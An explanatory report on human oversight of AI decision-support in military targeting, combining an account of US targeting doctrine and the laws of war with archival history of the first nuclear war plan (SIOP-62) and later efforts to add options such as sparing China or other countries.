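# Human oversight of AI-assisted military targeting and nuclear planning

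## How targets are chosen, where AI enters and what the law protects

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, with which weapon and for what purpose. Staff do most of it through files, lists and meetings, starting long before a strike and continuing after it. Militaries now use AI decision-support systems for parts of this work. These systems are software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or plans for a person to approve. In *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the British defence institute RUSI lists the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the militaries that use AI in targeting. Governments are also deciding how far to allow such tools into the planning of nuclear attacks.

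Human oversight here means that people have the power to understand, question, change or stop a proposed attack, and the time and information to do so. Signing a strike order is one form of oversight, but it comes late in the process, and how much it can accomplish depends on the earlier steps.

### What the law protects

The law of armed conflict, the treaties and custom that bind states at war, limits what a planner may put on a target list.

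Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects as such. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. An ammunition depot qualifies, but an apartment block does not, even if a planner believes that bombing it would break the enemy's will. Lawyers at US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear operations, likewise separate military advantage from "coercive value" in papers that Hayes (2026) obtained and summarised in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*.

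The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An army fuel truck parked in a crowded market is a lawful target, but killing forty shoppers to destroy it would be excessive. The law has no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. In a 2018 briefing in Hayes's collection, the command's lawyers called the judgment "highly open-ended" and partly moral.

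Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. If a five-year-old file lists a building as a barracks, someone should check recent imagery to see who uses it now. If soldiers still sleep there, the attacker should strike when the street outside is empty.

These duties also cover an uninvolved party, a country or population outside the conflict for which leaders execute a plan. Its towns contribute nothing to the enemy's military action, so the principle of distinction already forbids targeting them.

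### Conventional targeting, step by step

The fullest public account of the American targeting procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon revised the doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is still the latest one open to the public, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. The 2018 edition divides targeting into six phases, which overlap in practice.

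The first is the commander's aim, such as silencing the enemy's air defences for a week. The commander states that objective, sets priorities and limits, and decides who may approve what.

In the second phase, target development, analysts study the enemy's air defence as a system of radars, missile sites, airfields, fuel and communications, and look for the parts whose loss would weaken it most. They ask how quickly losing each part would affect the enemy, how long repairs would take and how much spare capacity exists. A promising object gets an electronic folder and becomes a candidate target.

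Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate by checking that it matches its description in the folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve this optional step for objects at high risk of misidentification or with both civilian and military uses, because vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. The agencies' findings do not bind the commander. Next, a board must validate the candidate by confirming that it complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when force is allowed). A valid target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply to it.

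The staff also keeps a no-strike list of protected places that forces may not attack, such as schools, hospitals and the embassies of countries outside the war. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the regional commander approves the list, and the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the data on schools, religious sites and other categories. A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Checking targets against the list cannot catch a school that nobody has entered in the database.

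In the third phase, specialists match weapons to targets. They work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the desired damage, then check whether the pairing is feasible. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say planners should discard a pairing if the target is in a country where American forces have no authority to use lethal force. Planners who know the limits of their authority will therefore have removed any uninvolved country from a conventional plan by the end of this phase.

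The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm a strike would cause. The 2015 instruction sets five levels of analysis. The analyst first uses reference tables to find the distance at which the weapon endangers bystanders, then looks for civilian objects within that distance. If there are any, the analyst examines the weapon, its fuze and the surrounding structures in more detail. The fifth level is a casualty estimate based on population density tables. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the president. The estimate is meant to inform the decision, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

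In the fourth phase, planners brief the commander on a ranked list, which the commander approves, rejects or amends. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on target recommendations and decisions. Orders then go to the units. In the fifth phase, crews plan their missions, confirm the identity of the target, check that striking it still serves the objective, and attack. The sixth phase is an assessment of the result, which informs the next round.

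All this describes deliberate targeting, where the staff knows the target in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets found during the day's operations, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter. The same legal standards apply, but the staff may know far less about the object before the strike.

### Nuclear planning

Nuclear planning involves many of the same tasks, but staffs do most of them in peacetime and store the resulting plans. The United States has kept a standing plan for general nuclear war since the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) of 1960.

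The Department of Defense describes the current sequence for nuclear planning in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. The president issues guidance on the purposes of nuclear weapons and on planning for their use. The Secretary of Defense turns this guidance into more detailed policy, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns the policy into instructions for the commands that write plans. In *US Nuclear War Plan Updated Amidst Nuclear Policy Review*, the Federation of American Scientists judged that the formal reason for one war plan was probably a set of these instructions, the new edition of the Chairman's nuclear supplement issued in June 2011.

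New presidential guidance takes time to reach the nuclear plans. The president issued guidance in April 2019, and the Department of Defense (2021) told Congress it was still working to bring military guidance and plans into line with it. President Biden approved another revision in 2024. *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance* (Schneider, 2025) discusses that revision, drawing on the unclassified report of November 2024. A president who changes the policy may therefore have to rely for some time on options that planners built under the old one.

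Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, vet and select the targets. Engineers at the Defense Intelligence Agency model how each structure would respond to a nuclear explosion and assign the structure a vulnerability number. Planners then choose the points at which to aim the weapons, which the Defense Department calls "desired ground zeros". Where possible, they place an aim point so that a single weapon damages several targets.

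Whether a target is adequately covered depends on damage expectancy, the probability that it suffers the specified damage. The department's formula is a chain of multiplications:

- probability of arrival = weapon reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defences
- damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

In an invented example, a weapon with a reliability of 0.9, a 0.95 chance of surviving until launch and a 0.9 chance of getting through defenses has a probability of arrival of about 0.77. If it has a 0.9 chance of doing the required damage once it arrives, its damage expectancy is about 0.69. A planner whose instructions require a damage expectancy of 0.9 must find a better weapon or add a second. Two such weapons, if their failures are independent, give 1 − 0.31², or about 0.90. The number of warheads therefore depends on the required damage expectancy.

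The formula has no term for harm to civilians or to a country downwind. Planners handle those harms in a separate analysis, with remedies such as a lower yield, a higher burst or an aim point moved off the centre of the target. If nobody adds such limits, a damage requirement alone pushes the default plan, whether a staff or a tool produces it, towards more weapons.

Finally, planners assign missiles, submarines and bombers and assemble the strikes into options. In a crisis, advisers brief the president on how likely an attack is to achieve its objectives and on its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications. Only the president can authorise the attack. If warning systems report incoming missiles, the president may have only minutes to choose among the prepared options, with hardly any time to write a new one. Commanders lower down have very little freedom to adjust a nuclear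 plan once it is under way.

### Where AI can act

RUSI lists the targeting tasks that AI tools now perform or assist. The table matches these tasks to the steps above. Its last column gives the corresponding nuclear task, which shows where a tool could fit but is not evidence that one is in use there.

| Step | Task for an AI decision-support system | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's aim | None on RUSI's list | Presidential and military guidance |
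| Target development | Fusing intelligence; spotting, identifying, classifying and tracking objects and people | Nominating targets; modelling their vulnerability |
| Choice of weapon | Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | Placing ground zeros; calculating damage expectancy |
| Harm estimate | Estimating collateral damage | Analysing danger to civilians and friendly forces |
| Plan and approval | Creating, testing and ranking courses of action; displaying them | Building options; briefing the president |
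| Strike | Tasking and synchronising forces | Carrying out the president's order |
| Assessment | Judging results after the strike | Assessing damage |

A course of action is one of the alternative plans that a staff or a tool puts before a commander. Every row except the first involves software, and one platform can cover several of those rows. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user of Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, can pick an AI-detected target, compare the available strike assets and order the attack from the same screen.

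Maven is still a decision-support system, because a person gives the order. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The boundary between the two is not fully settled, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Much of the disagreement is about the person's role. With a human "in the loop", a person must initiate any attack. With a human "on the loop", the system initiates the attack, which proceeds unless the person watching intervenes.

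According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the April 2026 doctrine describes current practice as keeping humans in the loop and envisions systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the 2026 war with Iran, likewise promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

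Both assurances concern the last step, where a person can be fully in the loop and still know only what the software shows them. Speed makes this worse. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it.

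### Approving a plan and approving a strike

The person who approves a plan sees only the options that other people, or a tool, have prepared. If a staff gives a commander three courses of action and all three begin with attacks on the national power grid, the commander can choose one, amend it or reject them all, but may never learn that a plan that spared the grid was possible.

The two approvals catch different mistakes. An officer reviewing a strike can notice that a bus has pulled up or that the launcher has moved. That officer is badly placed to notice that two hundred strikes, each tolerable alone, will together cut off a city's water, or that a whole category of target should never have been on the list. Reviewers can see those faults in the plan, while there is still time to ask why an object was included and what the planners assumed.

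Late objections are also disruptive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective and require a different set of targets. That advice is sound, but it also gives staff a reason to resist a lawyer who objects on the last day. The same doctrine rationed vetting in 2018 because analysts were scarce. If a tool generates more candidate targets, the share that gets careful review will fall unless commanders add reviewers or slow the process.

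With nuclear weapons, legal safeguards depend almost entirely on the earlier approval of plans. A president can use a withhold, a provision for executing a plan while sparing a named country or class of target, only if planners have already built it in. A memorandum from the late 1990s that Hayes published requires Strategic Command's legal adviser to review all operational plans and preplanned targets, with no exception for nuclear weapons. In the 2018 briefing from the same collection, the command's lawyers explained that subordinates must refuse clearly illegal orders but ordinarily need not second-guess their superiors on proportionality, and may presume an order lawful unless they know otherwise. Under this guidance, a launch crew would ordinarily not be expected to catch a disproportionate strike that the review had missed.

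## Archival evidence: war plans that struck countries outside the conflict

The best-documented plan of this kind is the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). A joint staff in Omaha, Nebraska, wrote it in about four months of 1960 and named it SIOP-62, after fiscal year 1962. General Thomas Power directed the staff and also commanded the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber and missile arm. The plan took effect in April 1961 and stayed in force through the Berlin crisis, until August 1962.

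The historian William Burr noted in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) that the government had never declassified any edition of the SIOP. Historians reconstruct the plan from official histories, letters between commanders, and the briefing that General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave President Kennedy in September 1961. Censors cut the charts from the briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), but released most of the text.

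### What the plan would have hit

SIOP-62 had 1,043 designated ground zeros, according to the official history that Burr obtained. Of these, 706 were in the Soviet Union and the other 337, almost a third, were in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. In 2009 the government was still withholding how the 337 were divided among those countries. Later papers give totals of 1,060 and 1,077, probably because the staff kept amending the plan as new weapons arrived.

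*Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a White House paper that proposed a much smaller strike on Soviet forces, gives a partial breakdown of targets by country in an annex on SIOP-62. The annex lists 295 urban-industrial complexes in the Soviet Union and 78 in China. The alert force, the bombers and missiles ready for immediate launch, would have attacked 49 of the Chinese complexes. Every country in what planners called the Sino-Soviet bloc had targets on the list.

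In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that an attack with the full force would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population and 16 percent of the Chinese, or about 104 million people in China, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The title's figure of 108 million does not match the percentage, since 54 percent of the Soviet population of 217 million is about 117 million. The estimate for Poland, which had Soviet air defence sites, was 2.6 million deaths. A table in Kaysen's annex puts the toll across six East European countries at about 4 million.

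These figures are probably too low. They include fallout only for the first 72 hours and assume that shelter blocks much of it. Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, warned that the planners' focus on blast led them to underestimate deaths from mass fires. He also cited the journalist Fred Kaplan's higher estimate that the full force would kill 285 million Russians and Chinese.

### One list for a bloc

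China was on the target list because of a decision about what counted as winning a nuclear war. In 1958 a secret committee showed President Eisenhower a study of a war in which the United States dropped a nuclear weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. Eisenhower thought this excessive and ordered a comparison of different sets of targets. The committee concluded that the United States could "prevail" only by attacking an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets.

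George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote in his diary that prevailing, in that study, meant killing over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. The Joint Chiefs later estimated 104 million deaths in China. Eisenhower approved the optimum mix in February 1960, and the projected deaths in China followed from it.

In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs turned the decision into instructions for planners to destroy the bloc's nuclear forces and main government and military headquarters, and to attack its major cities. The Omaha staff started with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. They scored each target by importance, for a total of about five million points, and then grouped the installations under about a thousand aim points.

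Kaysen explained that the planners assumed they could use the same plan however a war began, and that the only question was how far down the target list the available forces could reach. A war over Berlin could therefore lead to attacks on Chinese cities without anyone having decided that it called for them.

National policy had been more careful. A National Security Council paper of March 1959 called for force against selected targets in the Soviet Union "and as necessary in Communist China" and other bloc countries. Under that wording, someone had to look at the war under way and judge whether China needed attacking. The target list did not allow for that judgment, and General David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to the omission in February 1961.

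The planners had reasons for a single list. China had been a Soviet ally by treaty since 1950, so they could not count on its neutrality in a general war. Kaysen found that many officers also saw little point in being selective, because they expected the Soviets to strike American cities whatever the United States did. A single plan also meant that surviving crews would know which plan to carry out if a surprise attack destroyed the American command system.

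That last argument is a serious reason to have a simple plan, but it doesn't explain why the plan had to include China. Planners could have made the Soviet Union alone the standard target and kept the strikes on China as an addition, to be ordered if China entered the war.

Strategic Air Command had argued that its computers were a reason to put it in charge of targeting, but Navy investigators found in October 1960 that computers did less than 5 percent of the work. Officers sorted the targets by hand. Their instructions named a bloc without distinguishing between its countries, and the resulting plan attacked all of them. Software told to optimise the same list would have started with the same omission.

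### Why each target got several weapons

Eisenhower had approved a minimum assurance of delivery of 75 percent. Assurance of delivery is the probability that at least one weapon reaches the point of release over its target, a narrower measure than damage expectancy.

Suppose each weapon has a 0.7 chance of arriving and the failures are independent. The chance that all *n* weapons fail is 0.3ⁿ, so the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.3ⁿ. One weapon gives a 70 percent chance, just short of the minimum, and two give 91 percent. If the requirement is 95 percent, the planner needs a third.

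The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a real figure, the average delivery assurance of 56.8 percent per weapon that Kaysen reported for SIOP-62.

| Weapons assigned | At least one arrives (0.7 each) | Two or more arrive (0.7 each) | At least one arrives (0.568 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 49.0% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 78.4% | 91.9% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 91.6% | 96.5% |

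Planners assign extra weapons to a target in case some fail, but most usually arrive. If three weapons each have a 70 percent chance of reaching the same target, there is a 78 percent chance that two or more will. When Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, visited Omaha in February 1961, he reasoned that if planners sent four weapons to make sure one arrived, several would probably explode on Soviet territory and cause "fantastic" fallout.

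At the same meeting Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told McNamara that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force needed, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. York's figures match the formula. If each weapon has a 0.7 chance of success, a 70 percent requirement takes one weapon per target, 90 percent takes two and 99 percent takes four.

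Kaysen counted 3,423 weapons for 1,077 ground zeros, a little over three each. Spreading them evenly would have given each ground zero an assurance above 90 percent. The plan's average was 87 percent, presumably because the staff concentrated weapons on the most valuable targets, where each extra weapon raised the assurance by less.

Either way, the plan went well past the 75 percent minimum. Part of the excess came from rounding up, since planners can only assign whole bombs. Commanders also demanded higher percentages for some targets. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained in November 1960 of a 97 percent requirement for 202 ground zeros. According to Kaplan, the staff later cut that group to seven but required 95 percent for another 215.

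Planners assigned different kinds of weapons from different places to the same target, so that a single problem, such as one air base being out of action, would not stop them all. Kaysen cited one target, its name still censored, that was assigned a Jupiter missile, an Atlas, a Titan and three B-52 bombers.

None of these calculations depends on whether the target's country is at war. A Chinese airfield and a Soviet one with the same points and required assurance would get the same number of weapons.

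### Fire, fallout and the neighbours

The staff's method of counting damage also raised the number of weapons. Burke objected that it counted only blast and ignored heat and radiation. A factory that would burn down could therefore count as standing, which gave the staff a reason to send another bomb. The staff also counted a weapon that missed its target as doing no damage, although, in Burke's words, "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

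McNamara asked how many weapons the staff would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three, of 80 kilotons each. A single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed Nagasaki in 1945, so the planners would have used almost eleven times as much explosive power.

Fallout could reach countries that were not targets. The Joint Chiefs limited the radiation dose that friendly countries and Eastern Europe might receive, and told planners to avoid ground-level bursts in Eastern Europe, which produce the most fallout. According to the briefing to Kennedy, the aim was to avoid alienating people "assumed to be not responsible for the acts of their governments". People in China had no more say over their government than Poles did, but the briefing contains no mention of similar protection for them.

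The official histories disagree on whether SIOP-62 kept within the Joint Chiefs' limits on radiation dosage. According to Burr, the history of that plan says radiation would have exceeded the limits. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), which covers the next plan, says SIOP-62 had complied because planners set many weapons to explode in the air.

The way planners counted fallout may explain the difference. The SIOP-62 staff assumed that one weapon would explode at each ground zero, although they had assigned about three. They also used average seasonal winds and left out fallout from Soviet weapons. For the next plan, SIOP-63, the Joint Chiefs made them add up the fallout from successive weapons. The totals then exceeded the limits at some monitoring points, in some cases even after planners had reduced yields and raised the height of the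 explosions as far as they could. An actual SIOP-62 attack would probably have exceeded its limits too.

When calculating damage to the enemy, the staff assumed that some weapons would fail and assigned several to each target, but they calculated the danger to neighbouring countries as if only one would arrive.

### What Kennedy heard about leaving a country out

The flexibility section of the September 1961 briefing describes the fourteen "options" that SIOP-62 then had (Kaysen counted sixteen). They differed only in how long the forces had to prepare before launch. Under option 1 the alert force would launch at once, and under option 14 the entire force would launch after at least fourteen hours. None of the options was for fighting only the Soviet Union.

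However, planners had included a withhold option for Eastern Europe, which let the president spare any or all of the Soviet satellite states "except for defensive targets". To spare those targets too, he would have to tell the commanders early enough for them to change their plans.

China does not appear in that passage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did add that, because they kept control of their forces, the president could order them to withhold attacks on any category of target "in any area". Kennedy could perhaps have spared China by withholding attacks on each category of target there, but nobody had prepared a plan for that.

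They then warned him against using any of this flexibility. The plan was "designed for execution as a whole", and carrying out only part of it would carry "grave risks". Later waves of bombers depended on earlier ones to clear their way, and weapons held back might not survive to be used. Once the order had gone out, there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan".

They also argued that restraint would achieve little. About 800 of some 1,000 ground zeros were military, many of them close to cities, so fallout would kill millions even if no weapon was aimed at a city, and the Soviets might not notice that the attack was limited. This is a fair point about Soviet cities near Soviet bases, but it doesn't justify bombing China, whose leaders would have known whether nuclear weapons had fallen on their country.

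Hans Kristensen (2000) wrote in *The Awakening Asian Tiger* that the first SIOP had no provision for attacking the Soviet Union without also attacking China and the satellite states. This is too strong for the satellites, given the withhold that Lemnitzer described, and the evidence about China is mixed. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs and Power told McNamara that existing plans already allowed for exempting "one or more specific countries or areas". But the Strategic Air Command historians wrote that the SIOP-62 instructions had not mentioned withholds, and that the plan provided them only "to a degree".

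Most likely, a president could have tried to exempt China by special order, against his commanders' advice and with no ready-made way to do it. The Joint Chiefs required SIOP-63 to include an option to withhold strikes on China, so planners could evidently build one when asked.

### Countries in the way

The exception for "defensive targets" had a different origin from the attack on China. Bombers heading for the Soviet Union had to get past air defences at the edge of the bloc, so the plan called for striking those defences first. The briefing's phrase for this was "bomb as you go". Even if Kennedy had chosen to spare Poland, radars and missile sites there would have remained targets because they were on the bombers' route.

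Germany's 1914 plan for war with France also sent most of the German army through neutral Belgium, to get around the French border fortresses. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. By his later account, Moltke replied that this was impossible because staff officers had spent a year preparing the deployment of a million men, and nobody could improvise a new one. German troops entered Belgium three days later.

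The gap Moltke described was created by his own German general staff, which in 1913 stopped updating its separate plan for a main deployment in the east. His answer to the Kaiser resembled what the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy about reworking the SIOP. The historian David Rosenberg, whom Burr quotes, called SIOP-62 "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the general whose ideas lay behind the German plan.

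The comparison is limited because German planners knew that Belgium was neutral and chose to invade it for the military advantage, while the American staff put China on the list as part of an enemy bloc. The released papers contain little sign that the staff asked what to do if China stayed out of the war.

Neutral Austria may also belong here, because Warsaw Pact plans or exercises reportedly included strikes on it. Those reports are weak evidence unless a specific document supports them. A document from a training exercise would be weaker evidence than an operational plan, since officers often invent extreme situations for exercises.

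### What the archives leave open

Kennedy saw a chart of the ground zeros by country. Censors removed it from the version of the briefing released in 1986, so the number of weapons meant for China remains unknown. In August 1961, Power stopped his staff's manual war games of SIOP-62 and had the material destroyed after learning that civilian contractors had taken part in a similar Navy game.

Some gaps in the public record have narrowed. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* includes a secret report that Eisenhower had requested and that led to the SIOP. A 1956 Strategic Air Command target list is also public and covers some 1,200 cities, from East Berlin to Beijing, according to Fox News' *Declassified Cold War files reveal America's extensive nuclear target list*. But that list comes from a study of how many weapons the command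 would need, not from a plan that anyone could have ordered into effect.

Even a complete copy of SIOP-62 would not fully show what its planners intended. General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, complained that the plan reflected the forces available more than any precise objective. If he was right, planners may have included some Chinese targets mainly because they had weapons left to assign.

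A war plan also does not show what a president would do with it. Kennedy never had to choose, and the papers cannot show whether he would have spared the satellite states, tried to exempt China or ordered the whole attack.

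## Archival evidence: how plans were changed and leaders restrained

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, took Kyoto off the target list for the atomic bomb before the weapon was first used. In May 1945 the target committee had put Kyoto and Hiroshima at the top of the list. Kyoto had about a million people, and the committee thought that residents of an intellectual centre would better appreciate the weapon's significance.

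Stimson asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, for the target list on 30 May and refused to approve Kyoto as a target because of its place in Japanese history and culture. Groves kept pressing for Kyoto, and on 21 July, while Stimson was at the Potsdam conference in Germany, an aide cabled him that the military advisers still favoured the city. Stimson refused again and took the matter to President Truman. According to Stimson's diary, he warned that bombing Kyoto could leave the Japanese bitter enough to side with the Soviet Union after the war, and Truman agreed.

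Stimson kept Kyoto off the target list because he saw the list in time, Groves needed his approval, and President Truman backed him. But he did not object to bombing other cities. Officers added Nagasaki to the list in late July, and the second bomb fell there.

### Objections to the first SIOP

The best-known account of General Shoup's objection to attacking China relies on memory. In the usual version, Shoup saw a chart of expected Chinese deaths at a briefing and asked General Power whether the plan could leave China out if China was not fighting. Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that killing millions of Chinese when it wasn't even their war was "not the American way".

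Burr took this exchange from Fred Kaplan's 1983 history of nuclear strategy, which drew heavily on interviews. John Rubel, a Pentagon official who attended the briefing, published his own recollection in 2008, and Daniel Ellsberg, a former war-planning consultant, repeated it in 2017.

Shoup set out his objection in a memorandum to the other chiefs dated 11 February 1961. He conceded that the plan's procedures mentioned withholding strikes, but he wanted "precise provisions" for doing so routinely.

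Shoup wrote it late, after the chiefs and the defence secretary had reviewed the plan in Omaha on 1 and 2 December 1960. In *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, Admiral Burke called the presentation by Power's staff there "very comprehensive and very smooth". About a week after the review, the chiefs declared the plan satisfactory. It took effect on 1 April 1961 without the provisions Shoup wanted.

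Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, went to Omaha for a closer look in November 1960 with an assistant and the head of the CIA's scientific intelligence office. Burr writes that Power cooperated only because Eisenhower had signed a letter giving Kistiakowsky nearly the authority of the defence secretary.

Kistiakowsky reported that the damage criteria probably produced overkill and "unjustified" demands for more forces. Because the single target list also served for retaliation, five weapons might fall on an airfield whose bombers had already left. He also thought the alert force would do so much damage in a first strike that using the rest of the force might achieve nothing useful.

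Even so, he recommended putting the plan into effect because it was the best available in the circumstances. His main complaint was about the instructions Power's staff had been given, which they had followed. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the findings "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he had only weeks left in office. His defence secretary passed the report to the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, the day Kennedy took over. The Air Force replied in March, disputing a statistical comparison in an annex but avoiding the main criticisms.

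### Kaysen's smaller attack

In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had been at the White House for about a month, tried to show that a much smaller attack was possible. His plan covered only the forces that could reach the United States: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases and 16 aim points at missile sites, 88 in all.

Bombers could hit the staging bases an hour later, which left 62 aim points for the first wave. Kaysen assumed that 21 of the bombers could each strike two aim points, so 62 − 21 = 41 bombers could cover them all. To allow for losing a quarter of the force on the way, he divided 41 by 0.75 and got 55.

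Kaysen estimated that the first raid would kill between 500,000 and a million people. The SIOP-62 alert force would have killed 37 percent of the Soviet population, or about 80 million. The summary of his paper prepared for General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, also recommended restricting the attack to the Soviet Union, which would have spared China and Eastern Europe.

Kaysen called the plan "crude and sketchy". It assumed that bombers could fly in under Soviet radar and lose none to air defences, and he had no staff to test these assumptions. He estimated that 5 to 13 million Americans could die if the raid missed even a few Soviet weapons and they reached New York and Chicago.

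Kaysen's plan was also for a surprise first strike. He argued that the real choice might be between his attack and SIOP-62, and that his was plainly better if general war was certain. But if war wasn't certain, the smaller plan was dangerous because a president who would never order SIOP-62 might order this one. The Joint Chiefs offered no such option when they briefed Kennedy later that month.

### McNamara's options

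Kaysen could only suggest changes to the plans, but Robert McNamara, as defence secretary, could order them. On 5 May 1961 McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs how to give the president more choices, including ways to avoid cities and to spare one or more countries in the bloc.

In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* (1961), Lemnitzer replied that commanders would need a simple response in the chaos after a Soviet attack. He argued that a large number of options would make success less certain and "contribute to confusion". He promised a few carefully planned additions, but no earlier than the next plan, SIOP-63.

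According to Strategic Air Command, Power told the chiefs in February and June that the existing instructions were adequate, and in July he proposed to start work with them if no new ones arrived by 1 August. The chiefs were already drafting new guidance, which reached Omaha on 30 October.

The revised plan divided the targets into three tasks: nuclear forces, other military targets outside cities, and military, industrial and government targets in cities. The president could choose among five combinations, two for striking first and three for retaliation. Under any of them, he could withhold attacks on China or any satellite state. The plan took effect in August 1962, eighteen months after McNamara's first visit to Omaha.

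These choices created a lot of work for planners, who had to assign each of about 1,700 bombers different targets under different options. Nobody authorised more staff. The guidance required planners to settle any conflict over forces in favour of option V, the largest attack, so the smaller attacks got only the forces left over.

An insider quoted by Burr called the result "five choices for massive retaliation". Even in 1969 the smallest option would have used about 1,750 weapons against Soviet nuclear forces, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018).

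McNamara said years later that he and the president could have scaled down the attack themselves in a crisis. That seems optimistic, because in 1961, at least, nobody could selectively hold back alert bombers once they had launched. McNamara also admitted that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives".

### Destroying a "viable" society

The next round of guidance, for SIOP-64, shows how planners set their goals for killing. In *Review of the SIOP Guidance*, Taylor (1964), who had succeeded Lemnitzer as chairman, sent the chiefs a Joint Staff study of that guidance.

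The Joint Staff had examined what it would take to destroy the Soviet Union and China "as viable societies". It concluded that the existing instructions were enough for the Soviet Union. China was harder because 84 percent of its 709 million people lived in the countryside. Killing 30 percent of the population, or 212.7 million people, would need "an exorbitant weight of effort". After the thirty most important cities, each extra weapon would achieve much less.

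The study then applied another measure, the death of 30 percent of the urban population and the loss of half the industrial capacity. It put China's urban population at about 113 million, so the new standard implied some 34 million deaths. The existing option V already met this standard, and the study concluded that China "would no longer be a viable nation".

One standard required about six times as many deaths as the other, though both were supposed to describe the same result. In effect, the planners settled on a standard their weapons could meet. The study contains no argument that either number was needed to deter China or end a war.

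Senior review could make a plan harsher as well as milder. Taylor questioned whether a war game of the plan had shown any need to attack fifty Chinese cities, the number implied by the existing damage criteria, but he also asked whether the plan should put more effort into urban and industrial targets. One of the questions set after McNamara's meeting with the chiefs in Omaha in October 1963 was whether to give "more stress to population as the main target".

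The SIOP-64 guidance kept the country withholds, and the Joint Staff confirmed that the president could spare China or individual satellite states, including Albania, Bulgaria and Romania. The National Security Archive connects the interest in sparing Romania with a conversation in autumn 1963 between the Romanian foreign minister and Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state. The minister said that the Soviets had not consulted his government during the Cuban missile crisis and kept no nuclear weapons in Romania. Rusk assured him that American planners would take this into account.

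Another set of orders gave China no such protection. In March 1964 President Johnson approved instructions, code-named Furtherance, for commanders to follow if a nuclear attack cut them off from the president and his successors. The instructions required retaliation against the entire Communist bloc except Yugoslavia, even if China or some Soviet allies had not attacked. Johnson did not remove this requirement until 1968.

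### Three years of study for six months of work

In October 1966 McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs to examine nuclear attacks on China, with and without the Soviet Union in the war. In principle, the United States could already strike China alone by withholding the weapons aimed at the Soviet Union, but that attack would consist of whatever strikes the larger plan happened to assign to China.

An Air Staff brief of November 1969, *The Single Integrated Operational Plan*, describes what followed. The chiefs took ten months to agree terms of reference, and a study group reported in December 1967. In October 1968 the defence secretary asked for more work. The planners in Omaha answered in March 1969 that they could draw up suitable target lists but couldn't fit them into the SIOP under the existing guidance. Strategic Air Command and the Pacific commander then estimated that developing the options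 would take about six months.

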